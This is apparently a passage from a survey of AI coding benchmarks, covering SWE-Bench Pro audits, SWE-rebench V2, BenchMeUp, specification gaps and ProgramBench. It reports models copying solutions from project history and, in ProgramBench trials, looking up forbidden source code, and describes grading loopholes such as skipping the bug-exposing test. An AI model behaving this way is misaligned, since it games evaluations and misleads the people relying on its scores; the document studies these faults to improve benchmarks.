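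In a task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, the tests require incorrect behavior. The operator "is not one of" should return true for the value 3 and the list [5, 3.14159, 4], because 3 is not in the list, but the tests require false. A bug can also become the expected answer in AutoCodeBench, but here the project's human developers made the original mistake. They later corrected it, but the benchmark kept the earlier version.

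Lenient tests were less prominent in OpenAI's audit. The agents named them as the main fault in 4.1% of the public tasks, and the engineers did so in 9.4%. The random sample may have been better at finding them, because a filter that relies partly on failed attempts tends to pick out overly strict tests, and lenient tests cause few failures.

### How can a model score 80.3% if 30% of the tasks are broken?

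The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Models can evidently pass some broken tasks. The following calculation gives the smallest number of broken tasks the top model could have passed, by assuming that it solved every sound one.

| | Using the agents' count | Using the engineers' count |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Tasks passed at 80.3% | 587 | 587 |
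| Broken tasks passed, at least | 56 | 105 |
| Tasks with low-coverage tests as the main fault | 30 | 69 |
| Passes that low coverage can't explain, at least | 26 | 36 |

Low-coverage tests make a task easier, so it is unsurprising that models pass them. Models can also sometimes pass a strict test by following the conventions of the surrounding code to guess what the test requires. On SWE-bench Verified, the top submissions still solved an average of 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged as too strict, compared with 88% of the other tasks.

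Some models may have memorised the answers. Anthropic screened Verified and Pro for signs of memorisation before it released Claude Opus 4.7, and excluded suspicious tasks from its headline scores, according to *SWE Atlas* (2026). Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, found that other models had copied the correct solution from the project's version history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

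Another audit's error rates also suggest that the top scores include passes of this kind. Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark, reports 25% false negatives and 8% false positives in SWE-Bench Pro's grading. These could be shares of the right and wrong answers respectively, or shares of all attempts. The second reading fits VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, which says that about a third of the verdicts were wrong. On either reading, if the rates applied to every model and task, no model could score above 75%. A model that scores 80% must therefore meet the tests' unstated requirements more often than the audited models did, or have had easier tasks.

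Test conditions may also explain part of the eight-month rise. The starting figure of 23.3% matches GPT-5's score at medium effort with a spending limit of $2 per task. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9% with that limit and 41.8% without it in Deng and colleagues' main results.

### Correcting the errors in both directions

Researchers have tried to correct SWE-bench Verified by making its tests either stricter or looser. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) made them stricter by generating more tests, much as EvalPlus did for HumanEval. The first new tests covered relevant code that the old tests never ran. A language model then wrote plausible but wrong patches, and the researchers added tests to catch them. Of 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new ones. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to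 fifth place.

In one Django task, a patch has to supply a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original tests use only a text password. Yu and colleagues added a test with a non-text password, and 25 patches that had passed the original tests failed it.

Aggarwal and Hu used Claude Opus 5.5 to loosen the tests for each flagged task by removing requirements that the task description doesn't specify. The unfixed code still had to fail the new tests, while the developers' fix and the patches that had passed before still had to pass. Of 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, 61% now passed. If all the newly passing patches are correct, each of the top 30 submissions solved 33 to 60 more tasks than its score shows, which would raise that score by 7 to 12 percentage points.

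That is an upper limit, because loosening any test will let some wrong patches through. As a check, the researchers had the model loosen the tests of tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the patches that had failed then passed. Most of these came from five tasks. In the samples the researchers inspected, the patches for four of the five fixed the reported case but missed a related one.

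Corrections lowered scores by an average of about 15 points in the first study and raised them by a median of about 9 points in the second. Because these corrections go in opposite directions, the overall scores may be closer to the truth than the individual verdicts, as happened with the repaired tests in *CodeAssay*. But all 30 agents changed rank under the stricter tests in the first study, and 28 of 30 did under the looser tests in the second.

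Neither study settles which verdicts were right, since both relied on language models to decide what a task requires. That can be hard to decide. In the Django password example, one reviewer might say that any competent fix should handle a password stored as a number, and another that the issue never asked for it.

### Would maintainers merge the patches that pass?

Software projects can reject a patch even if it passes the tests. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches that models had written for Verified tasks. METR did not tell the maintainers which patches came from AI. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them, so METR scaled its results to this baseline.

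After that adjustment, the maintainers would have merged about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. They rejected some for poor style, but others broke unrelated code or did not solve the problem. On average, the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader.

The models had one attempt each, whereas a human developer would usually get comments and revise the patch. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, and later models may do better.

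METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. The sample was small and not random, and the maintainers applied a higher standard than the benchmark does, so this result does not necessarily contradict the evidence that the tests are often too strict. A maintainer might reject a patch that resolves the issue in clumsy code, even though it should pass under the benchmark's own rules.

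### Expert authors, AI auditors and published records

After its second audit, OpenAI named no replacement for SWE-Bench Pro but asked for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. In February, it had also argued for keeping such tasks private, citing GDPval, its own benchmark of professional work, in which experts write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the results. An author writing a task for this purpose can match the description to the tests and accept any solution that behaves correctly. If the solution has never been public, a model can't have memorised it.

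Datacurve's DeepSWE benchmark follows much of this advice. According to the research group Epoch AI, its 113 tasks are original, their solutions were never added to the public projects, and each task has a hand-written checker that tests behaviour without requiring a particular implementation. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

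OpenAI therefore had a commercial interest in criticising SWE-Bench Pro, where Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 points, compared with 64 to 84 on the index's other tests. But other evidence supports OpenAI's main finding. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 35% of the public tasks as too strict, and the independent reviewer had objected to the benchmark months earlier.

Experts who write tasks from scratch also leave out requirements. In the *TestJack* study, Yao and colleagues found underspecified prompts in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks (25.7%). They counted a prompt as underspecified if it failed to state a requirement that most of the passing models had skipped. Since those models passed, DeepSWE's tests did not enforce the missing requirements. These gaps harm scores less than the ones in SWE-Bench Pro.

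Expert review is expensive, and OpenAI's second proposal is to use AI agents to find faults. In its July audit, the agents and the engineers assigned overlapping kinds of fault in 74% of the cases the agents flagged. The agents were more cautious than the engineers and more likely to miss low-coverage tests. They can still help check a whole benchmark repeatedly. Other researchers use agents to collect new tasks and look for unstated requirements.

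In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) calls for "no leaderboard without an audit trail" and wants every published score to come with audit results, the hidden requirements in the tests, the checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark. OpenAI published the totals from its SWE-Bench Pro audit but not its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't recalculate a model's score excluding the broken tasks.

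OpenAI released all of its reviewers' ratings from the 2024 screening, and Aggarwal and Hu later used them to measure how accurate their AI judges were.

Keeping a benchmark private protects its answers from leaking, but it also prevents outsiders from finding faults like those in Verified and Pro. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI advertised a score of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on a test called Expert-SWE (Internal) without explaining what the test contained or how anyone had reviewed it.

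SWE-Bench Pro has 858 secret tasks as well as its public ones. If a model does much better on the public tasks, it may have memorised some of their answers. Comparing the scores would not reveal faulty tests, though, because Scale AI built both sets in the same way and they probably have similar faults.

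## SWE-rebench V2 and BenchMeUp: repository tasks collected by software agents

Each project in a benchmark like SWE-bench needs an environment in which its tests will run. The makers of early benchmarks often prepared these environments by hand, which limited how many projects they could cover. SWE-bench covers 12 projects, all in Python. Software agents can now do much of this work. Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) used them in *SWE-rebench V2* to collect 32,079 tasks from 3,617 projects in 20 programming languages.

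Researchers at the cloud company Nebius built the collection mainly to train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from whether its answers pass. Training can tolerate some faulty tasks, but faults matter more when researchers use the same tasks to compare models.

### From 29.5 million code changes to 32,079 tasks

The tasks use the same format as SWE-bench, with an issue as the specification and the project's own tests as the oracle. The pipeline has five stages.

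1. A program searches public GitHub activity for merged pull requests that resolve an issue and change test files. It drops projects with few closed issues or few stars, GitHub's measure of popularity.
2. An agent explores each project, tries to install it, reads the error messages and revises its scripts until the tests run. It does this once per project, using the version from the most recent task, and the pipeline reuses the scripts for the project's other tasks.
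3. The pipeline adds the developers' new tests and runs the whole test suite before and after their fix. At least one test must go from failing to passing, and three repeated runs must give the same results.
4. Three language models judge whether each issue is clear enough to implement.
5. One of these three models then labels likely problems, such as tests that require a name the issue doesn't give. The pipeline also lists the functions and classes that the tests use.

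| Requirement | Pull requests left | Projects left | Share of pull requests kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29,511,758 | 145,306 | |
| Includes tests | 8,593,722 | 101,958 | 29% |
| Has a linked issue | 805,598 | 50,797 | 9% |
| Project is popular and active enough | 583,809 | 21,692 | 72% |
| Tests run, and at least one goes from failing to passing | 41,349 | 4,006 | 7% |
| Issue is clear | 33,049 | 3,701 | 80% |
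| Three runs agree | 32,079 | 3,617 | 97% |

About one pull request in 920 becomes a task. Many of the others drop out only because they have no linked issue, so Badertdinov and colleagues also released more than 120,000 tasks with descriptions that a language model wrote from the pull request and the code change.

Such a description can give away the answer. To see how often this happens, the researchers generated descriptions for 509 pull requests from SWE-Bench Pro and had a language model compare them with the originals. The model flagged 23% as revealing an extra implementation detail and 2.4% as giving away the solution. The researchers therefore treat these additional tasks as less reliable than the main collection.

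### Why building the environment is the bottleneck

The pipeline loses 93% of its remaining candidates when it tries to run them. Some have no test that goes from failing to passing, but only 4,006 of the 21,692 projects produced at least one working task.

To run a project's tests, an agent needs compatible versions of the programming language, the system libraries and every package the project uses. An incompatible version may not cause an error until much later. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent setting up DataHub, which combines Java, Python and a web interface that runs on Node. The agent installed Node 17 without error at the seventh step. The web interface failed at the fourteenth, because Node 17 comes with a security library that no longer supports an old method the interface needs. Undoing the latest command would have left Node 17 in place, and starting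 again would have discarded the steps that had worked.

*Multi-Docker-Eval* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, December 2025) measured how well agents do this work. It gave ten models 334 issues from 40 projects in nine languages, together with the developers' fixes. For each issue, the model had to build an environment and write a test script that failed before the fix and passed after it. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, succeeded 37.7% of the time.

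| Average outcome across the ten models | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| The environment did not build | 36% |
| The agent produced no working test script | 18% |
| The script passed on the unfixed code | 13% |
| The environment lacked something the script needed | 3% |
| Success | 30% |

Stronger models wrote better test scripts but were hardly any better at building environments. Success rates also depended heavily on the software around the model, averaging 31% with a system of four cooperating agents that retried after failures and 9% with a single agent that did not retry.

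By November 2026, agents could set up many more projects. HerAgent, a system by Li and colleagues, divides the setup into blocks, such as installing system packages or setting up a language. It saves a snapshot after each block that passes a check, so it can return to the block that caused a problem. In the DataHub example, it would go back to the point just before the agent installed Node. HerAgent raised the success rate from 52.0% to 85.0% on the projects in Installamatic-Bench and from 46.3% to 70.4% on those in SetupBench, and cut costs by up to 94.5%.

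These figures can't be compared directly with the 37.7% from 2025, because SetupBench doesn't require a test script for a particular issue. The largest cost saving came from a comparison that used GPT-4.1, so newer models might do better still. HerAgent still failed on 16 of the 54 SetupBench projects.

Repeated attempts help too. Badertdinov and colleagues tested their setup agent on 103 projects that people had already set up by hand. The best version reproduced the correct set of fail-to-pass tests for 27.1% of the projects in a single run, and for 62.7% at least once in ten runs. A fixed procedure that didn't let the model explore the project reached 12.1% in a single run and 15.7% in ten.

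For the full collection, the researchers ran the agent once per project, to process as many projects as possible. Each run cost about 9 cents, or $1,900 for all 21,692 projects. Ten runs per project would have cost about $19,000 and probably saved many more projects, which means that much of the loss came from the choice of budget.

The pipeline also used a lot of computing time, which these model fees don't reflect. It built 583,809 environments, one for each candidate, which took about 26,400 hours of machine time, or 49 minutes for each task kept.

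### Which projects drop out

Automatic collection greatly increased the number of projects, but it favours those that are easy to build. Common causes of build failure included missing system libraries, incompatible tool versions and packages that require a private login. SWE-rebench V2 also requires each project to fit in a single container, an isolated package containing software and everything it needs to run. This excludes many systems that depend on separate databases, message queues or other services.

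Agents' success also varies by programming language. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, agents succeeded 54.5% of the time in Go, which has a uniform way to install packages and run tests. They did much worse in C/C++, Java and Rust, where a build often depends on the compiler and system libraries. Python and Go supply 42% of the tasks in SWE-rebench V2, probably partly because their projects are easier to set up, though the number of suitable pull requests in each language also matters.

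Older code is also at a disadvantage because the agent works out the installation scripts for a recent version of each project, and those scripts may fail on a version from several years earlier.

A high score on such a collection is therefore weaker evidence that a model can handle software that is old or has many connected parts. We can't tell from the surviving tasks how much worse it would do on the missing ones. Each task also comes with a working environment, so the collection doesn't test whether a model can build one, which is a part of real programming work that agents still often fail at.

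### How many unclear issues remain

Badertdinov and colleagues tested their clarity filter against the ratings that OpenAI's human reviewers gave 1,699 SWE-bench tasks in 2024, but nobody checked the 32,079 tasks one by one.

With the prompt chosen for the pipeline, 83% of the issues the filter rejected were ones the reviewers had also found too vague, but the filter caught only 10% of the vague issues. The reviewers had rated about 38% of all the issues too vague, and removing the ones the filter rejected would lower that share only to about 36%. Another prompt caught 40% of the vague issues, but about a third of its rejections were wrong.

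Those results are for a single judge, and the pipeline uses three. According to the paper, a task is kept only if all three find it clear, so together they should catch more vague issues than any one of them. But when the researchers required the judges to agree, the share caught fell from 22% to 6%. That drop makes sense only if all three had to reject an issue before the filter removed it. Under either rule, the filter probably misses most vague issues.

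The diagnostic labels can help remove some of the faulty tasks that the filter misses. To develop them, the researchers ran seven models on 300 tasks and studied the failures. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, solving 25.2% of the tasks with one attempt each. The top score on SWE-bench Verified was about 81% at the time. Some models fixed the issue correctly but failed because they hadn't guessed a name that the tests required. Others failed fairly, because they broke another part of the project.

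In a later comparison, five models with up to three attempts per task solved 26% to 34% of the tasks labelled clean, but only 4% to 8% of those labelled as having a problem. The two groups were similar in language and size of change. The labels therefore identify tasks that models tend to fail, though some of those tasks may be hard for legitimate reasons.

A benchmark needs only a few hundred tasks, and this collection is large enough that benchmark makers could reject every doubtful task and still have plenty left. Training needs far more tasks, so Badertdinov and colleagues preferred a filter that rarely discards good ones.

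### BenchMeUp: a benchmark from a written description

SWE-rebench V2 produces one kind of task, while *BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, October 2026) presents a system that builds different kinds of benchmark from a researcher's description. For example, a researcher might ask for real bugs from popular, actively maintained Java projects, each with a test that exposes the bug.

A language model first turns the description into search rules and a construction plan, and a second model reviews both. This step defines vague terms that several agents working in parallel might otherwise interpret differently. In the Java example, "popular" became "at least 100 stars".

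Search agents then look for candidates. One found a fix for an identifier that had become too long in the SOS project. A construction agent separated the developers' change into the fix and the new test, and wrote scripts to build the project and grade an answer. The system reran these scripts in a fresh container. The test had to fail without the fix and pass with it, and the grading script had to reject an empty answer.

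Of the 198 tasks that BenchMeUp eventually built, 108 had failed at least one rerun in a fresh container, most often because the build relied on something left over in the agent's own container. The agents received the error messages and corrected their scripts.

Bouzenia and Pradel asked for 50 tasks in each of four categories: repairing bugs, writing tests that reproduce reported issues, finding compiler settings that make programs faster, and fixing warnings from a code-analysis tool.

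| Result | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Candidates that construction agents tried | 332 |
| Built | 198 |
| Packaged after a final check | 196 |
| Usable from start to finish by existing tools | 189 |
| Met all the criteria for a valid task | 180 |

Finding and building a task took 36 minutes and cost $0.79 on average. Search, which used Claude Opus 5, accounted for 64% of the cost, while construction with a cheaper DeepSeek model took most of the time. These figures leave out the researchers' own work. Their descriptions averaged 1,291 words, and they revised each one up to six times in response to the reviewing model.

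For comparison, Bouzenia and Pradel gave the same descriptions to Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent. Only 10 of the 200 tasks it delivered met all the criteria, so the rules, the shared plan and the repeated checks seem to matter a great deal.

Bouzenia and Pradel caution that a task can run correctly without being valid. Most of the 18 invalid tasks were about reproducing issues. The researchers also inspected 40 tasks by hand and judged three invalid, although all three had passed every automatic check. In two, the agent had written its own description of the problem instead of using the original issue. In the third, the test exercised code unrelated to the issue.

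Six of the 40 had a faulty grading command. For example, a model could mark the test that exposes a bug as one to skip. No test would then fail, so the command would accept the answer even though the bug remained. A simpler command that only ran the tests correctly reported that none had run.

BenchMeUp's tasks are spread more widely across projects than those in some older benchmarks. Its 50 bug repairs come from 31 projects, an average of 1.6 per project. Defects4J, an established collection of Java bugs, has an average of 49 bugs in each of its 17 projects. But the construction agents dropped 134 of the candidates they tried, and Bouzenia and Pradel found that a stronger model dropped fewer. The model used to build the benchmark therefore partly determines which projects end up in it.

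### Computing resources can change the score

Two laboratories can give the same model the same tasks and get different scores because one allows more memory or time. A HumanEval answer needs few resources to run, but an agent working on a whole project installs packages, compiles code and runs tests before it submits anything, so limits on the environment can stop it from finishing.

Anthropic measured this effect in *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (February 2026). Scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the fewest resources, which is often more than the gap between leading models. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time.

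Some of the failures come from brief peaks in memory use, which can stop a task in an environment with no spare memory, however capable the model is. A summary of Anthropic's findings, *Infrastructure configuration affects agentic coding evals as much as model capability*, recommends doubting any lead below 3 points unless the testers publish their settings.

Terminal-Bench's developers used Anthropic's method to set new limits on time, processors and memory for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more resources than the tasks needed, then chose limits that did not affect the results. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, and most remaining errors are refusals or answers that exceed the maximum length.

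Environments also change after a benchmark's release. Seven of BenchMeUp's packaged tasks were unusable, some because outside software had changed since the agents built them. SWE-rebench V2 reduces this risk by storing each finished environment (26 terabytes in total), but its developers still expect to rebuild some.

*Benchmarks as Software* (2026) calls the backlog of such repairs "benchmark maintenance debt". In a study of Terminal-Bench, the researchers used an agent to find faults and propose repairs, then reran the reference solution to check the repairs. The repairs changed individual scores noticeably but left the ranking of agents much the same.

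### Tests that require unstated details

A task can run reliably and still be unfair if passing its tests requires information that the description never states. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, calls this a *specification-oracle gap*. The missing information could be a constant's name, a module's location or the exact wording of a message. The pylint task in SWE-bench Verified has such a gap because its description never mentions `get_annotation`. When a task has a gap, the benchmark partly measures whether a model reproduces details of the original developers' code.

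Ding wrote a program that looks for these gaps in five programming languages without running the code. It examines every name, file path and fixed value that a test depends on. On examples Ding set aside for checking, 89.2% of the gaps it reported were real (precision), and it found 92.9% of the real ones (recall).

Ding applied the program to *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark in which agents develop a project through a series of milestones, many of which depend on earlier work. Of the 98 graded milestones, 25 had a test that depended on a name or path that the description didn't state and a model couldn't infer.

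Ding then examined 35 published runs, comparing *build units*, parts of a project that compile together. Units with such a dependency passed in 19.4% of runs, while comparable units without one passed in 51.6%. If the units were otherwise equally difficult, the missing details prevented about six in ten of the passes agents would have achieved.

The affected units could also have been harder for other reasons, but a second experiment makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Ding withheld one hidden name from the reference solution in 128 cases, and in 126 of them the unit's tests no longer compiled. A model could therefore implement everything in the description and still fail every test in the unit.

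Removing the affected tests left the ranking of agents largely unchanged, presumably because the gaps lowered most agents' scores by similar amounts. However, the tests shifted scores within individual projects and favoured agents that reproduced the original names. SWE-Milestone can therefore still show which agent is better, but its scores understate how much of the described work the agents can do.

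Ding also examined four other benchmarks and found that the number of gaps seemed to depend on how their makers had written the task descriptions. Gaps affected a third or more of the tasks when the descriptions were release notes or summaries by a language model, but there were almost none when the makers had screened the tasks or written them to fit their tests. The gaps' effect on scores also depended on the grading system. With only four benchmarks, other differences between them could explain part of this pattern.

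It is still a warning for automatic collection, because language-model summaries are the easiest way to describe thousands of code changes. The additional 120,000 tasks in SWE-rebench V2 are described this way.

Ding's program looks only for names, paths and fixed values, so it can't find every unfair test. It would probably miss the SymPy task in SWE-bench Verified, whose tests cover two issues that the description leaves out. Aggarwal and Hu's language-model judges also look for missing behaviour.

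The "almost none" finding does not rule out other flaws in the descriptions. Audits by OpenAI and by Yao and colleagues found missing requirements in SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE, even though people had written or expanded the descriptions in both.

### Stating the details without giving away the solution

The obvious remedy is to add the missing details to the description. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend a feature over several stages, a software agent writes two documents for each stage. One describes the required behaviour, and the other lists the names, inputs, constants and error messages that the tests use. A program then searches for names that appear in the tests but not in the documents, and people check the selected tasks. The lists of functions and classes in SWE-rebench V2 serve the same purpose.

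Too much detail in a description makes a task easier, because a list of new functions can reveal how the developers divided up the work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tries to limit this by requiring each description to give a competent engineer all the public behaviour needed to pass the hidden tests without prescribing the internal design. Three models from different companies judged each description without seeing the reference solution, and all three had to approve the same text. All 4,404 descriptions in the benchmark met this standard.

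The writers and reviewers of these descriptions had seen the hidden tests. This makes it easier to match the descriptions to the tests, but it also means the descriptions are not an independent check on them. If a test requires the wrong behaviour, a writer can remove the mismatch by asking for that behaviour in the description.

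## ProgramBench: generated tests that compare a rebuilt program with the original

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a compiled program, which it can run but not read, and the program's documentation. The model has to write new source code, in any programming language, for a program that behaves the same way. Because the model can run the original, the benchmark doesn't need a written description that matches its hidden tests. Meta released the benchmark in May 2026 with 200 tasks, each based on an open-source program.

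The original programs range from small command-line utilities to the database SQLite and FFmpeg, which converts audio and video. Their median length is 8,635 lines of code. A model has up to six hours and 1,000 steps for each task.

### Keeping the original code out of reach

The tasks would be easy if a model could find the original code. In early trials, Yang and colleagues allowed internet access but forbade models from looking up the source code. Nine language-model judges read the records of each attempt. By majority vote, they found cheating in 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's tasks and 21% of Claude Opus 4.6's, mostly source-code lookups. The judges often disagreed, for example about whether a model was allowed to read the code of a third-party library stored on the machine.

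The final version of ProgramBench has no internet access. File permissions prevent models from decompiling the program, and the grader deletes any copy of the original before testing, so a model can't submit the original in a thin wrapper.

None of this removes what a model remembers from training. Yang and colleagues required models to use a different programming language from the original program's, which should make memorised code less useful. Scores fell for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but rose by 4.2% for all three GPT models. The experiment can't isolate the effect of memory, because some models may work better in the language they switched to.

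### How an agent writes the tests

An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 builds each test suite.

1. It reads the source code, documentation and any existing tests, and runs the program on various inputs. It then writes tests that check the program's output, the files it creates or its exit code, a number that is normally 0 if the program succeeded.
2. It measures which lines of the source code the tests run, and writes more tests to reach the others.
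3. A linter, a program that looks for suspicious patterns in code, flags tests with weak checks. The agent has to revise these tests and any that fail on the original program.
4. A final filter runs the tests on the original several times and on a dummy, a program that is obviously wrong. It discards every test that the original doesn't pass consistently or that the dummy passes.

This produced 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per task. About a fifth came from the projects' own test suites. When Yang and colleagues asked an agent to write a complete suite in one pass, without the coverage measurements, it produced only about 28 tests per task.

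The linter and the trial runs reduced the average share of a task's tests that the dummy passed from 18.5% to 3.7%. Four leading models also scored 20 to 30 points lower on the stricter tests, though their ranking stayed the same.

### One test that survives and one that doesn't

One of the finished tests is for the database DuckDB. It creates a small table in which Alice has the value 100 and Bob has 200, and then asks for the names with values above 150. In simplified form, it makes these checks:

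```python
assert result.exit_code == 0
assert "Bob" in result.output
assert "Alice" not in result.output
```

One of the paper's examples of a weak test runs a program with the `--help` option and makes a single check:

```python
assert result.exit_code == 0
```

The table shows how three programs would do on these tests. The third is invented.

| Program | Database test | Help test |
|---|---|---|
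| The original | Pass | Pass |
| A dummy that prints nothing and reports success | Fail | Pass |
| A fake that prints "Bob" whatever the request | Pass | Pass |

The final filter would discard the help test because the dummy passes it. To keep the test, the agent would have to add a check on the help text itself.

The database test survives even though the fake passes it, so the dummy run guarantees little. A dummy is much easier to catch than the wrong answers of real models, which EvalPlus used to choose the tests in its reduced set. The linter should have flagged the database test, since one of its rules covers any search for a string shorter than 15 characters. But a flag only prompts the agent to revise a test, and the final filter doesn't enforce the linter's rules. The fake would still fail most of DuckDB's other tests, so one weak test does little harm in a large suite.

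### Why a running program is a strong oracle

The original program supplies the expected output for any input, as the reference solutions do in EvalPlus and AutoCodeBench. If the agent misunderstands the program and writes a test that expects the wrong output, the test fails on the original and the filter removes it.

In ProgramBench, unlike in those two benchmarks, the model being tested can also run the original program. If the documentation doesn't say how the program handles an empty file, the model can run it on one to find out. The four models that Yang and colleagues examined in detail spent between 23% and 34% of their actions running or inspecting the original.

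Models can also choose their own internal design. The tests run the program from outside, so unlike the pylint test in SWE-bench Verified, they can't depend on the name of an internal function. Models used the original's programming language in only half of their attempts. Among solutions that passed at least 75% of their tests, the median length was 1,173 lines in three files, compared with 3,068 lines in 15 files for the originals.

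For this reason, Yang and colleagues describe ProgramBench as a test of software design. But the grade measures design only indirectly, since a tangled program in a single file passes if its behaviour is right. The tests also don't measure speed or memory use, so a much slower program could get full marks.

### Bugs, hidden corners and exact text

The original program's bugs become requirements for the rebuilt one. If the original rejected 31 December as an invalid date, as one of HumanEval's faulty solutions did, the rebuilt program might have to reject it too. Requiring the mistake is fairer here than in HumanEval because the model can observe it, but a model that fixes the bug could lose points.

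The model under test also has to think of trying that date. The agent that writes the tests can see unusual cases in the source code, while the model has to find them by experiment. Yang and colleagues argue that this makes a task difficult but not impossible. They found no test that used an undocumented option or subcommand, which is good evidence against completely hidden features. But a documented option can still behave unexpectedly with an unusual value, and no model can try every value.

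Other behaviour goes unchecked because no test reaches it. In a sample of 100 projects, the generated tests ran an average of 79.7% of the original's lines, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests. However, many of the projects' own suites were not designed to test the whole program. In 12 projects that did have whole-program tests, the generated tests covered slightly less on average, 62.2% compared with 66.1%. Coverage was only 46.7% for FFmpeg and 13.0% for Doxygen, which generates documentation from code.

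Comparing outputs also brings back some of the problems of string matching. If the original prints "error: no such file" and the rebuilt program prints "error: file not found", a test that looks for the original wording would fail, though a user would hardly notice the difference. The linter's rules make this more likely, because they discourage short strings and checks that accept either of two answers. A looser check, however, would let through more programs like the fake that prints "Bob". The model can at least see the required wording, which it usually can't when a benchmark compares its answer with a hidden one.

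Benchmark makers can also limit the problem by choosing suitable programs. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) presents a similar benchmark from Epoch AI, whose makers picked four programs by hand for an early version because they thought a person could feasibly rebuild them. Yang and colleagues decided against such judgements because they are subjective and hard to make at scale. For example, the importance of a result's eighth decimal place depends on the program, and it may be vital in one that calculates a satellite's path.

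They did check for outputs that might depend on rounding or on the order in which a program stores its data. They found five tasks where this could plausibly matter, but found no tests in those tasks that relied on it. They didn't treat the wording of messages as a problem in this check.

A few tests may also reject a perfect copy. One published test for the compression program zstd compresses 4,096 random bytes, sets the middle byte of the compressed file to 255, and requires the program to detect the damage. Random data barely compresses, so about once in 256 runs that byte will already be 255. The file is then undamaged, and a correct program fails the test because it reports no error. Repeated runs on the original program seldom expose such a rare fault, since the test would have about a 96% chance of passing even ten runs in a row.

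### Scores at release and since

None of the nine models in the paper fully solved a task, which requires passing every test. The best models passed about half of the tests on average.

| Model | Tasks fully solved | Tasks with at least 95% of tests passed | Average share of tests passed | Average number of model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 3.0% | 51.2% | 93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 2.5% | 52.0% | 260 |
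| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.6% | 48.5% | 475 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0% | 0% | 38.3% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 0% | 36.6% | 94 |
| GPT 5 mini | 0% | 0% | 15.9% | 15 |

Claude Opus 4.7 passed 73.8% of the tests on the easiest group of tasks and 25.0% on the hardest. Difficulty depended on the original program's length and the number of outside packages it used.

The limits on time and steps explain little of the failure, because models submitted their work themselves in 98.1% of attempts. GPT 5.4 usually wrote nearly all of its code in one go and stopped soon afterwards. Across all attempts, the number of calls correlated only weakly with the score (0.27), although more calls might still have helped.

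About a week after the release, GPT-5.5 became the first model to solve a task completely, according to Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), an interview with Yang. One task is 0.5% of the benchmark. AnotherWrapper's *ProgramBench* (2026), an online ranking, lists a score of 87.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. The ranking doesn't define the score. It is probably the average share of tests passed, because solving 87.6% of the 200 tasks in one attempt each would mean solving 175.2 tasks, which is impossible. The score therefore suggests rapid progress on partial solutions, but doesn't show how many programs the model rebuilt completely.

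The two measures differ so much because a single failed test leaves a task unsolved. If a program had a 99% chance of passing each of 770 tests, and the results were independent, it would pass all of them only about 0.04% of the time. At 99.9% per test, the chance would rise to 46%. Real failures aren't independent, since one missing feature can cause dozens of tests to fail, but small errors still affect the stricter measure far more.

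The share of tests passed has a different weakness, because it depends on how many tests the agent happened to write for each feature. If 60 of a file converter's 100 tests check its help text and error messages, a program that can't convert any files could still score 60%. Yang and colleagues caution that the measure is useful only for comparing models and doesn't reliably show how much of a program works.

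### What ProgramBench Vetted changed

Vetto, a different group, built *ProgramBench Vetted*, a set of 50 tasks based on the same idea. Vetto audited the original dataset and says it needed better controls for duplicate tests, environment quality, opportunities to cheat, and fairness. It wants each point to reflect the intended behaviour, so that a model can't earn most of its score by copying a program's superficial features or exploiting a fault in the grading.

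To widen coverage, Vetto has five leading models write tests in up to 15 separate runs per program. Like the original pipeline, it keeps only tests that the original program passes and a dummy fails. It then removes redundant tests so that extra runs don't multiply the credit for the same behaviour.

Other agents inspect the environments and tests for faults, including leaks of the original code, and try to earn points without doing the work. When they find a fixable problem, a repair agent makes a limited change and the task goes through the same checks again. People review the cases that the agents repeatedly fail to fix, and make the final decision on every task.

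The original paper had already addressed some of these problems. Yang and colleagues found that early environments contained leftover build files that revealed the original code, so they moved the finished program into a separate, clean environment. They also searched for undocumented options to check fairness. But they describe no step for removing duplicate tests, which makes the criticism about duplicates the most convincing of the four.

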